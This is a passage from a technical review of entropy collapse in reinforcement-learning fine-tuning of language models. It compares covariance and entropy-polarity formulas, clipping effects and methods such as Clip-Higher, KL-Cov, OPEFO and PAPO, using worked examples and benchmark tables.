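An option is "probable" if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy in that context, and "rare" if it is below. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, exp(−H) is the probability each would have if they were all equally likely. In the colour example this threshold is 0.45, so "red" is probable and the other two colours are rare. Entropy collapses when the two cases that lower entropy outweigh the two that raise it.

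Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, add a correction to this rule. When a model samples one token and training reinforces it, that token's logit rises and every other logit falls a little. Counting all of these changes gives

change in H ≈ η A × [ −p (ln p + H) + Σ p(u)² (ln p(u) + H) ],

where p is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues call A times the bracket the entropy polarity of the update. Its sign gives the direction of the entropy change and its magnitude gives the size. The sum equals the covariance between p and ln p, so it can't be negative. As a result, a token slightly above the dividing line still raises entropy when training reinforces it.

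The next table applies this formula to the colour example, with an advantage of 1 for whichever answer the model happens to sample.

| Sampled answer | Change per unit of step size | How often the model samples it | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.141 | 0.7 | −0.099 |
| Green | +0.332 | 0.2 | +0.066 |
| Blue | +0.321 | 0.1 | +0.032 |

One sample of "blue" raises entropy more than twice as much as one sample of "red" lowers it, but the model samples "red" seven times as often. Zhang and colleagues use this imbalance in frequency to explain why entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse.

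The contributions in the last column add up to zero, apart from rounding. If every sampled answer had the same advantage, entropy would therefore stay the same on average, even though probable tokens are sampled more often. Entropy falls in expectation only if probable tokens also tend to have higher advantages, which is the covariance condition again.

### The role of positive advantages

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. They reason that a positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of all the others. Since the model mostly samples probable tokens, probability concentrates on tokens that were already likely. A negative advantage does the reverse and spreads probability out.

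They tested this by training on only one kind of token at a time, with four updates per batch.

| Tokens used in training | Final entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Advantage of zero or more | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Advantage of zero or less | 0.884 | 2.180 |

Hao and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

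The experimental result is clear, but it doesn't follow from the covariance formula. Let q be the chance that a response turns out right if it continues with a given token. Training only on correct responses gives that token an expected advantage proportional to q, and training only on wrong responses gives it one proportional to q − 1. Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't change a covariance, so for a given prompt the formula predicts that entropy will move in the same direction in both cases. If ordinary training lowers entropy, training only on wrong responses should lower it too.

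In the experiments it did the opposite, so something outside the formula must be the cause. Clipping and reusing each batch are obvious candidates, since the formula includes neither. Jin and colleagues point out that clipping shifts the balance between positive and negative advantages. Their frequency argument is therefore best read as a description of typical GRPO training, not as a consequence of the first-order theory.

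Jin and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps separate the effect of the advantage's sign from that of the covariance. Clip-Cov, which drops a small share of high-covariance tokens from each update, raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.209 nats. Dropping the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages raised it only to 0.058.

### Entropy flow

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the same competition as a flow. They estimate the entropy change caused by every token in a batch, add up the increases and the decreases separately, and compare the totals. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the total decrease was far larger than the total increase during the first 50 steps, while entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. The net flow then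 approached zero as entropy levelled off.

This tracks the two opposing totals over time, whereas a single covariance gives only their net effect. Xu and colleagues use the totals to rebalance the two sides during training. Saying that decreases outweigh increases means the same as saying that the covariance is positive, so this doesn't identify a new cause.

Their most useful evidence on causes comes from comparing eight updates per batch with one. With a single update, the model that learns from the responses is the same one that generated them, so there are no outdated samples and clipping has no effect. Entropy still collapsed along a very similar curve, so clipping and reused data aren't necessary for a collapse, though they can speed one up.

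The close similarity is harder to interpret because Jin and colleagues found a gap between one update per batch and four. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate 2.8 times higher for single-update training in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the higher rate could have closed much of the gap.

The token formulas behind these accounts also differ, despite their shared terminology. When each batch is used once, the estimate by Hao and colleagues multiplies A (ln p + H) by 1 − p. Xu and colleagues say they derive theirs from it, but they multiply by (1 − p)² instead. Neither formula includes the sum over the vocabulary that Zhang and colleagues use. Because 1 − p and (1 − p)² always have the same sign, both formulas sort tokens into the same two groups, but for a token with a probability of 0.9 the estimated sizes differ by a factor of ten. Xu and colleagues cite the measurements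 by Hao and colleagues as evidence that their own approximation is accurate, but those measurements tested the formula with 1 − p.

### Do the formulas hold in a real transformer?

These derivations all assume a separate parameter for each logit in each context. But a transformer computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of other tokens in other contexts.

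Jin and colleagues trained models only on maths, yet the models' entropy also fell on the text of instruction-following prompts, though by less than on maths prompts. If logits were independent, maths training could not have changed the entropy on those other prompts. The formulas therefore describe the effect of each token's own update and leave out the spillover from updates to other tokens.

Hao and colleagues measured how much this and the other simplifications matter. During ordinary GRPO training of three models, they compared the actual entropy changes with their own estimate and with the covariance estimate of Cui and colleagues. The table gives each estimate's Spearman and Pearson correlations with the actual changes. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits.

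| Model | Covariance, Pearson | Covariance, Spearman | Hao and colleagues, Pearson | Hao and colleagues, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The covariance estimate is almost useless here, but that doesn't refute the theorem, which compares each token's log-probability with the average in its own context. For individual tokens, Cui and colleagues instead compare it with the average over the whole batch. Hao and colleagues criticise this for assuming the same entropy everywhere.

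In a context where one token has a probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, reinforcing the most likely token lowers entropy. That token's log-probability is −0.69, but if most tokens in the batch are nearly certain, the batch average might be −0.2. The estimate would then count the token as rare and wrongly predict that reinforcing it raises entropy.

The estimate by Hao and colleagues does much better, and it does so in models with shared weights. But its Pearson correlation of 0.42 means it accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the entropy changes. They also stress that its mean squared error is below 0.001, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the changes. The evidence supports using the estimate to rank tokens by their effect on entropy, but not to predict the size of each change.

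Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five different ways and recorded both the plain and the natural version of the covariance at each step. Both versions generally correlated only weakly with the measured entropy change, including in a run with one update per batch. That result is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues, who reported that covariance and entropy change followed similar curves in single-update training.

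They suspect the optimiser, because the derivation assumes that each weight moves in direct proportion to its current gradient. Language-model trainers generally use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. AdamW also carries momentum from earlier batches, so the entropy change at one step partly reflects data from previous steps. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because Hao and colleagues also leave the optimiser out of their formula, and their estimate still ranks tokens fairly well.

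The first-order approximation is probably a smaller problem. In the colour example, a natural-gradient step of size 1, ten times the earlier size, lowers entropy by 0.317 nats when "red" earns the reward, close to the 0.312 that the formula predicts. Hao and colleagues argue that their approximation is accurate because learning rates are below 0.0001. That argument is incomplete because the learning rate limits the change in each weight, and small changes in billions of shared weights can add up to a large change in a logit. The formulas also hold the contexts fixed. If training leads the model to write different kinds of responses, average entropy can change even when the distribution in each context stays the same.

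Interventions give stronger evidence for the direction of the effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models using only the updates that their formula predicted would raise entropy, or only those it predicted would lower it. With the entropy-raising updates, entropy held steady or rose, but the models learned less. With the entropy-lowering updates, reward improved early on, but entropy fell rapidly and the models explored less later in training. The formula was mostly right about which updates raise or lower entropy, even though it leaves out shared weights and the optimiser.

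They also found that the updates that raised entropy most were concentrated on connecting and structural words such as "and", "that", "first" and "step", while those that lowered it most more often involved words such as "find", "values", "product" and "final". This fits the earlier point that some of the entropy a trainer preserves may be variety in wording, not in answers.

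## Clipping, reused samples and narrow data

The covariance formula leaves out clipping, but clipping can change entropy even when the reward contains no information. Clipping depends on r, the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one. With the usual ε of 0.2, the objective stops reinforcing a token once r rises above 1.2 and stops penalising a token once r falls below 0.8. The effect on entropy depends on which tokens reach these limits, and most of them are rare.

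### Why rare tokens reach the limits first

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's starting probability, so the rare token can rise only to 0.012, a gain of 0.002. The common token's limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

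The next table shows both tokens over four updates on one batch, assuming each update adds 0.1 to the token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Updates | Common token | Rare token, no limit | Rare token, limit 1.2 | Rare token, limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
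| 3 | 0.924 | 0.0135 | 0.0122 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.0148 | 0.0122 | 0.0135 |

With a limit of 1.2, the rare token stops rising after two updates while the common one continues. In the training runs in *DAPO*, the tokens stopped by the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2, which is consistent with this example. *DAPO* proposes Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Reducing the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

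The lower limit also acts mainly on rare tokens. If each update subtracts 0.1 from a token's logit, the rare token falls below 0.8 times its original probability after three updates, and the common token after 13.

Reinforcing a rare token raises entropy, and penalising one lowers it. The upper limit therefore blocks updates that would raise entropy, and the lower limit blocks updates that would lower it. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) by making each limit depend on the token's probability. When they widened the upper limit for rare tokens and tightened it for common ones, entropy rose steadily. The same change to the lower limit made entropy fall steadily.

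### Entropy falls even under random rewards

With real rewards, the effect of clipping is hard to separate from the effect of learning. Park, Kim and colleagues therefore trained models on rewards decided by a coin flip in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). These rewards don't depend on the response, so the covariance between advantage and log-probability is zero on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the covariance formula then predicts constant entropy.

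Entropy instead fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model when both limits were the same distance from 1. That distance was 0.2 for the first two models and 0.1 for OLMo-2, which changed slowly. Entropy in the Qwen model also fell when Park and colleagues changed the odds of the coin or drew rewards from a normal distribution. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it, with or without a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. These models are small, and the training used 16 updates per batch, which gives clipping many chances to take effect.

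To explain the result, they add two clipping terms to the covariance formula. For each token, let s = −ln p − H, which is positive when the token is rarer than the dividing line exp(−H). For the natural gradient,

change in H ≈ η × ( −Cov(ln p, A) + L − U ).

L is a sum over the tokens that have passed the lower limit. Each contributes p × s × the average size of its negative advantages, with positive ones counted as zero. U is the same sum for tokens that have passed the upper limit, but it uses their positive advantages and counts negative ones as zero. If the clipped tokens are rare, both sums are positive, so clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit lowers it. Under random rewards, the covariance term is zero, leaving only L − U.

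Park and colleagues report from experiments that the upper limit has the larger effect when both are set to 0.2. One reason may be that tokens reach the upper limit sooner. In the worked example, the rare token took two updates to reach it and three to reach the lower limit. Clipped tokens also count in proportion to their current probability, which has risen for tokens above the upper limit and fallen for those below the lower one.

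### Does the argument apply to real models?

The signs of L and U depend on the distribution. The proof requires one "head" token to hold nearly all the probability in a context, and it covers a single update from a sample of that token. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the required head probability is about 0.987, even with a very small step size.

On grade-school maths problems, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of contexts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training, and in 86% after 360 steps. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share before training was 50%. The proof therefore covers many contexts, but it leaves out those where the model is choosing between several plausible tokens, which contribute most of the entropy.

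To test the assumption, Park and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random initial weights, whose token distribution is close to uniform. Under random rewards, its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data. They take this as evidence that the bias comes from the shape of a pretrained model's distribution. But entropy is at its maximum for a uniform distribution, where any small update barely changes it, so it would probably have stayed nearly constant in this experiment whether or not their explanation is right.

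Their test on Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary transformer, is more convincing. It used the AdamW optimiser and real GRPO advantages. After one shared update, they copied the model, optimiser state and data order, then made a second update in four ways: with no limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. They measured entropy on the same fixed text each time and averaged the results over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, with about 397,000 response tokens in total.

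The lower clipping limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats in that one update, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Each effect had the same direction whether or not the other limit was active. The model had shared weights and AdamW carried momentum from earlier steps, so this result answers the main objection to the covariance formula, at least for the direction of the clipping effects.

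Real rewards also push entropy down. With the lower clipping limit at 0.8 and no upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. As noted earlier, entropy also collapsed with a single update per batch, where clipping cannot act. Clipping therefore changes how fast entropy falls, and sometimes whether it falls, but it is only one of the causes.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards affect accuracy. Some earlier studies reported large gains on MATH500 for Qwen-Math models, while others found no consistent improvement or even a loss. Park and colleagues suggest that the main effect of training with random rewards may be lower entropy, which may in turn affect reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, and they report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. But they conclude that neither the clipping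 bias nor the fall in entropy causes the gains.

### Runs with different limits

Jin and colleagues varied the limits under real rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. Entropy was 0.37 nats before training.

| Setting | Lower limit on r | Upper limit on r | Final entropy | Maths avg@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
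| Clip-Lower | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% |

These results agree with those of Park and colleagues, who say that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy. Despite its name, Clip-Lower clips less at that limit than the default does, because it moves the limit from 0.80 to 0.72 and fewer tokens reach it. It has the lowest entropy in the table. Clip-Tighter moves the limit to 0.88, which causes more clipping, and it ends with more entropy than the default. Jin and colleagues describe this by saying that raising the lower threshold reduces collapse, where the threshold is the limit on r, not ε.

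Removing both clipping limits raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.067, which fits the claim that the upper limit has the stronger effect when both are at 0.2. But entropy still fell by 0.30 nats without any clipping, compared with 0.35 under the default settings, so most of the collapse in this model had other causes.

Clip-Higher ended with eight times the entropy of the run with no limits, even though removing the upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further than raising the limit to 1.28 does. This is probably because Clip-Higher keeps the lower limit, which protects rare tokens from large decreases in probability.

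### Several updates on one batch

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several weight updates from each batch of responses. Jin and colleagues divide a batch into smaller parts and update the model once per part. By the last update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. Other versions of PPO train on the same responses more than once.

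Making more updates per batch changes entropy for two reasons. First, AdamW rescales its steps, so an update from a quarter of the batch can move the weights about as far as an update from the whole batch, and four such updates can move them several times as far. If entropy is already falling, the extra movement makes it fall faster. Second, clipping can affect only the updates after the first, because r is exactly 1 until the weights change.

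With the default clipping limits, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Under Clip-Higher, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates. Jin and colleagues conclude that extra updates amplify the change in entropy in either direction.

That rule can hold only from the second update onwards. With one update per batch, no token reaches either clipping limit, so Clip-Higher should behave exactly like the default, under which entropy fell. The rise in entropy under Clip-Higher must therefore come from later updates, where the different limits can take effect. More updates amplify an existing trend in entropy, but can also reverse it by activating clipping.

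Extra updates also raised the reward on the training problems more than they improved test scores. Pass@64 fell as well, which Jin and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of overfitting.

### Small and narrow training sets

Entropy can also fall further when the training problems are few or similar. To test this, Jin and colleagues grouped about 17,000 maths prompts into 1,000 clusters by the model's internal representation of each prompt. They built narrow subsets from the largest clusters and compared them with random subsets of the same size. The smallest narrow subset had 616 prompts from nine clusters.

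| Prompts | Final entropy, clustered | Final entropy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The full set gave 0.118. These results match the full-data run with one update per batch, so clipping is unlikely to explain the differences.

The clustered subset ended with lower entropy in four of the five comparisons. Jin and colleagues conclude that lower diversity makes the collapse worse, but the evidence for an effect of similarity alone is weak. In the fifth comparison, at 5,031 prompts, the clustered subset ended with higher entropy, and the difference was larger than in three of the other four.

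The effect of size is much clearer, especially between 1,246 and 616 prompts, where entropy was about 70% lower for the smaller subset in both columns. But using fewer prompts also means repeating each one more often. Over the same number of steps, a prompt in the smallest subset comes up about 28 times as often as one in the full set. The drop in entropy may therefore come from repetition rather than reduced diversity, with the model settling on fixed answers to problems it has already seen many times.

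Lower entropy did not always mean lower accuracy here either. The model trained on 616 clustered prompts scored 45.1% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the full set, but its pass@64 was lower (69.6% compared with 74.4%). The model trained on 616 random prompts scored 41.2% on average, although its entropy was nearly the same.

### Reading an entropy curve

When rewards are random, a model can't learn anything useful from them, but entropy still falls with ordinary symmetric clipping. The optimiser's settings can therefore lower entropy by themselves, so a falling entropy curve alone can't show that a model has found better answers or that the reward has reinforced its errors.

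Different settings can also produce very different entropy curves in runs with similar accuracy. In the runs with different clipping limits, Clip-Higher and Clip-Lower had almost the same average accuracy, 44.0% and 43.9%, but their final entropies differed by a factor of 34. Before comparing two entropy curves, a researcher needs to check that the runs used the same clipping limits, number of updates per batch and training prompts.

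A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings would give a baseline for how much entropy falls without any learning signal. The baseline would be rough because real rewards change which tokens reach the clipping limits, so the effects of clipping and of the learning signal don't simply add up.

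## Methods that hold entropy up during reinforcement learning

Methods for preventing entropy collapse add a term to the training objective, restrict the updates to particular tokens, or change how much the model learns from each response. Most of them keep entropy up, but it is less clear whether this improves the model. The gains vary widely between tests, and some runs with collapsed entropy score just as well.

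### Terms in the objective

The simplest method is to add an entropy bonus, αH, to the objective, where H is policy entropy and α is a fixed coefficient. Jin and colleagues note that α is hard to set, because a large value makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect.

Those two values can be close together, as a single token choice shows. If token v leads to an average reward of R(v), the distribution that maximises average reward plus αH gives each token a probability proportional to exp(R(v)/α). Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is best, and choosing any other lowers the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points. With α = 0.01, the best token is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as each of the others, but there are so many others that it gets only about 0.1% of the probability. With α = 0.001, the best token is e^50 times as likely as each of the others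 and is practically certain to be chosen.

Training approaches this optimum slowly because the bonus pushes a token's logit by −αp(ln p + H), which is tiny for unlikely tokens at first. This may explain why the damage can appear late in a run. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 0.01, entropy began to grow out of control after about 400 steps, and the responses suddenly became much longer. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also report a runaway rise, which they call entropy explosion.

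An adaptive coefficient avoids having to guess α. He, Liu and colleagues introduced one in 2025 with Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. The trainer chooses an entropy threshold δ and a step size β, then applies two rules at each training step k:

α(k) = c(k) if H(k) < δ, and 0 otherwise;

c(k+1) = c(k) + β if H(k) < δ, and c(k) − β otherwise.

The bonus acts only while entropy is below the threshold, and it grows for as long as entropy stays there. In Jin and colleagues' rule, c can become negative if entropy stays above the threshold long enough. When entropy next fell below the threshold, the bonus would push it down further, so an implementation should keep c from going below zero.

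Jin and colleagues tested two values of the threshold δ. With δ set to the model's starting entropy of 0.3657 nats, average accuracy on maths was slightly higher than without the bonus. With δ = 0.2, entropy ended almost exactly on target, at 0.197 nats, but average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 43.1%.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Cui and colleagues that a fixed bonus is hard to tune and doesn't raise scores. The adaptive rule controls entropy successfully, but its best average gain in accuracy was only 0.4 points.

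Other tests of a fixed bonus, which is meant to encourage exploration, gave mixed results. In the clipping experiments by Chen and colleagues, the bonus scored below GRPO in 8 of 12 comparisons across two models. Zhang and colleagues found average gains of only 0.3 and 0.1 points over DAPO on six maths benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found a larger gain, from 45.5% to 47.8%, but the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 32 attempts (pass@32) fell from 59.8% to 50.1%.

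*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds entropy to the advantage instead. Each token's advantage gets a capped bonus that depends on the entropy in its context, and the optimiser treats this bonus as a constant. The model therefore learns more from tokens it chose while uncertain, but the objective does not reward it for staying uncertain. When Jin and colleagues tried this, entropy fell to 0.017 nats, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, yet average accuracy rose to 45.5%. Pass@64 was 71.0%, compared with 71.3% for GRPO, so they did not reproduce the improvement at large k that the original paper reports.

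ProRL, a 2025 recipe by Liu, Diao and colleagues for long training runs, uses a KL penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference model. It periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained.

An example with two answers shows the effect of a reset. Both are equally likely under the reference, but only one earns a reward of 1. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.73, with an entropy of 0.58 nats. Learning then stops. If the trainer makes this model the new reference, the probability can rise to 0.88, and after another reset to 0.95, with entropies of 0.37 and 0.19 nats. Each reset therefore lets learning continue but lowers entropy further. Resets can slow a collapse, but they can't bring back an answer the model no longer produces.

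### Limits on particular tokens

Cui and colleagues restrict only the tokens that their covariance formula blames most for the collapse. Both of their methods begin by computing a covariance term for every token in the batch:

```
for each token t:
    c[t] = (logp[t] - mean(logp)) * (A[t] - mean(A))

Clip-Cov:
    S = small random set of tokens with positive c[t]
    leave the tokens in S out of the update

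KL-Cov:
    S = small set of tokens with the largest c[t]
    for each t in S:
        loss[t] += beta * KL(rollout model, current model)
```

Clip-Cov removes the chosen tokens' influence completely, while KL-Cov still lets the model learn from them but penalizes large changes. The size of S controls how much entropy the method preserves.

The best results, including the KL-Cov gain mentioned earlier, come from *Recipe* (2025), documentation that Cui and colleagues wrote for verl, an open training library. The next table also includes results from other groups. Rows use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. The averages for Chen and colleagues are unweighted means of their six benchmark scores.

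| Test | Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| verl | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 53.6 | 53.0 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 47.8 | 46.0 | – |

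Clip-Cov's results range from 5.2 points better than GRPO's to slightly worse. Even on the same model, Xu and colleagues found a large gain, while Jin and colleagues found none.

The 32B result also depends heavily on two small benchmarks. KL-Cov gained 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each, but only 0.4 on MATH-500 and 0.8 on Minerva. The published averages also differ from the plain means of the seven benchmark scores. For the 32B model, the plain means are 51.6% for KL-Cov and 50.6% for Clip-Cov, half the published gap. For the 7B model, Clip-Cov has the higher plain mean.

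It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters. Hao and colleagues found that batch-level covariance hardly correlates with actual entropy changes. When Jin and colleagues instead dropped random tokens with positive advantages, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, but pass@64 was lower, at 73.1% compared with 75.8%.

Gradient-preserving clipping, the method of Chen and colleagues, works through the PPO limits. Those limits determine which tokens keep their gradients, and as described earlier, making them depend on a token's probability can push entropy up or down. Chen and colleagues use a limit that narrows linearly as the token becomes more probable, and combine the two effects in three schedules:

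- **Increase, then decrease.** The upper limit starts in its entropy-raising form and returns to the standard 0.2 by the middle of training. The lower limit then moves gradually into its entropy-lowering form.
- **Decrease, increase, decrease.** Entropy falls normally at first while the upper limit moves gradually into its entropy-raising form. In the second half of training, the lower limit moves into its entropy-lowering form.
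- **Oscillating decay.** The trainer switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy reaches 20% of its initial value, and back again when it exceeds a ceiling. The ceiling falls steadily from the initial entropy to that 20% floor. If entropy starts at 0.5 nats, the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling halfway through training is 0.3.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first schedule raised the average to 56.1%, well above GRPO and Clip-Higher in the table. Its training reward was lower than the other methods' early on and higher later. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same schedule reached only 47.4%, below Clip-Higher, and oscillating decay did best at 48.4%. On Phi-4-14B, which is from a different model family, the first schedule again did best, raising the average from 52.6% to 56.4%.

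The best schedule therefore varies, and a trainer has to choose one before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues recommend the second schedule for base models, but it performed worse than oscillating decay on the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

### Reweighting and selecting responses

Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ, because those tokens seemed to drive the collapse in their experiments. They call this Positive-Advantage Reweighting and test three versions. The first keeps λ at 0 for half of training, then raises it steadily to 1. The second raises it from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the data. The third starts at 0 and adjusts λ according to entropy, lowering it by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 nats and raising it by 0.05 otherwise, while keeping it between 0 and 1.

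The third version did best on maths, though its gain over GRPO was small. It averaged 45.7% with a pass@64 of 73.2%, compared with 45.0% and 71.3% for GRPO. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.4% to 6.9%, about as large a drop as with the adaptive bonus, and its pass@64 on IF-Eval fell from 70.4% to 66.1%.

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to make the total entropy change in each batch zero. It starts from the two entropy-flow totals described earlier, the estimated increases (U) and decreases (D). Entropy-raising updates are multiplied by 1 + λ and entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, where

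λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

If the increases total 2 and the decreases total 3, λ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. The method makes one weight update per batch.

OPEFO scored 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5% for GRPO with eight updates per batch. GRPO with one update per batch is a fairer baseline and scored 50.1%, so OPEFO's rebalancing added 2.3 points. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it added 1.8 points.

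Even this gain is puzzling, because λ was so small. Xu and colleagues report that λ stayed positive throughout training and averaged about 0.001, so on average the method changed the updates by only 0.1%. Since λ was always positive, that average means it can't have exceeded 0.01 in more than a tenth of the steps. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave a score of 49.8%, slightly below GRPO with one update. Either a few large adjustments produced most of the gain or some of it is noise.

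Polarity-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), by Zhang and colleagues, uses the entropy polarity formula described earlier to sort updates by whether they should raise or lower entropy. It then multiplies the advantages in the two groups by different weights. The weights depend on how fast entropy is falling now compared with a short warm-up period. If s is the smoothed change in entropy per step and s₀ is its value during warm-up, a negative number, then

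progress = (s − s₀) / (−s₀), held between 0 and 1;

weight on entropy-lowering updates = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × progress².

Entropy-raising updates get the reciprocal of the weight given to entropy-lowering updates. Suppose, for illustration, that w_min is 0.8 and w_max is 1.1. If entropy is falling as fast as it did in the warm-up, progress is 0, so entropy-lowering updates get a weight of 0.8 and entropy-raising updates get 1.25. If entropy is falling half as fast, the weights are 0.875 and 1.14. Once entropy is very low, the method stops reweighting.

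Zhang and colleagues compared PAPO with DAPO, which already includes Clip-Higher and is therefore a stronger baseline than plain GRPO. PAPO raised the unweighted average over six maths benchmarks from 32.3% to 33.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 37.3% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. It also reached DAPO's late-stage training reward with about half as much training.

Cao and colleagues combine two kinds of entropy in a method called SENT. Before training, they sample eight responses per prompt and calculate answer entropy, which they call semantic entropy. They train first on the half of the prompts with lower answer entropy and then on the rest. During training, they apply a KL penalty only to tokens in low-entropy contexts, with a coefficient of 2 if the token has high covariance and 0.5 if it doesn't.

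The "easy" stage can also include prompts to which the model already gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, because prompts are ranked as easy when the model's answers are consistent.

SENT's largest gains are over a weak baseline. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 37.8% accuracy before reinforcement learning, 34.9% after GRPO and 44.0% after SENT. GRPO therefore made the model worse, possibly because responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that learned to write long chains of reasoning. SENT did improve on the original model, but part of its lead over GRPO could come simply from a penalty that kept the model closer to the original.

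With SENT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30% to 50% (six more problems), but its average accuracy on MATH500 fell from 74.8% to 73.8%.

Entrocraft, by Li and colleagues, discards whole responses to control entropy. The trainer chooses a target curve for entropy, like a learning-rate schedule. If entropy falls below the curve, the trainer leaves out some responses with positive advantages, so the remaining update raises entropy or at least lowers it less. Discarding responses with negative advantages should do the opposite. Leaving out positive-advantage responses resembles Positive-Advantage Reweighting with a weight of zero, except that Entrocraft leaves out only selected responses and follows a target that changes during training. Li and colleagues report the longer improvement and higher pass@32 described earlier, but each discarded response wastes the computation used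 to generate it.

### Do the gains come from higher entropy?

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, different methods that reached the same entropy had noticeably different results, which suggests that higher entropy isn't itself what improves performance. The table shows maths averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch.

| Method | Final entropy | avg@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
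| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, δ = 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

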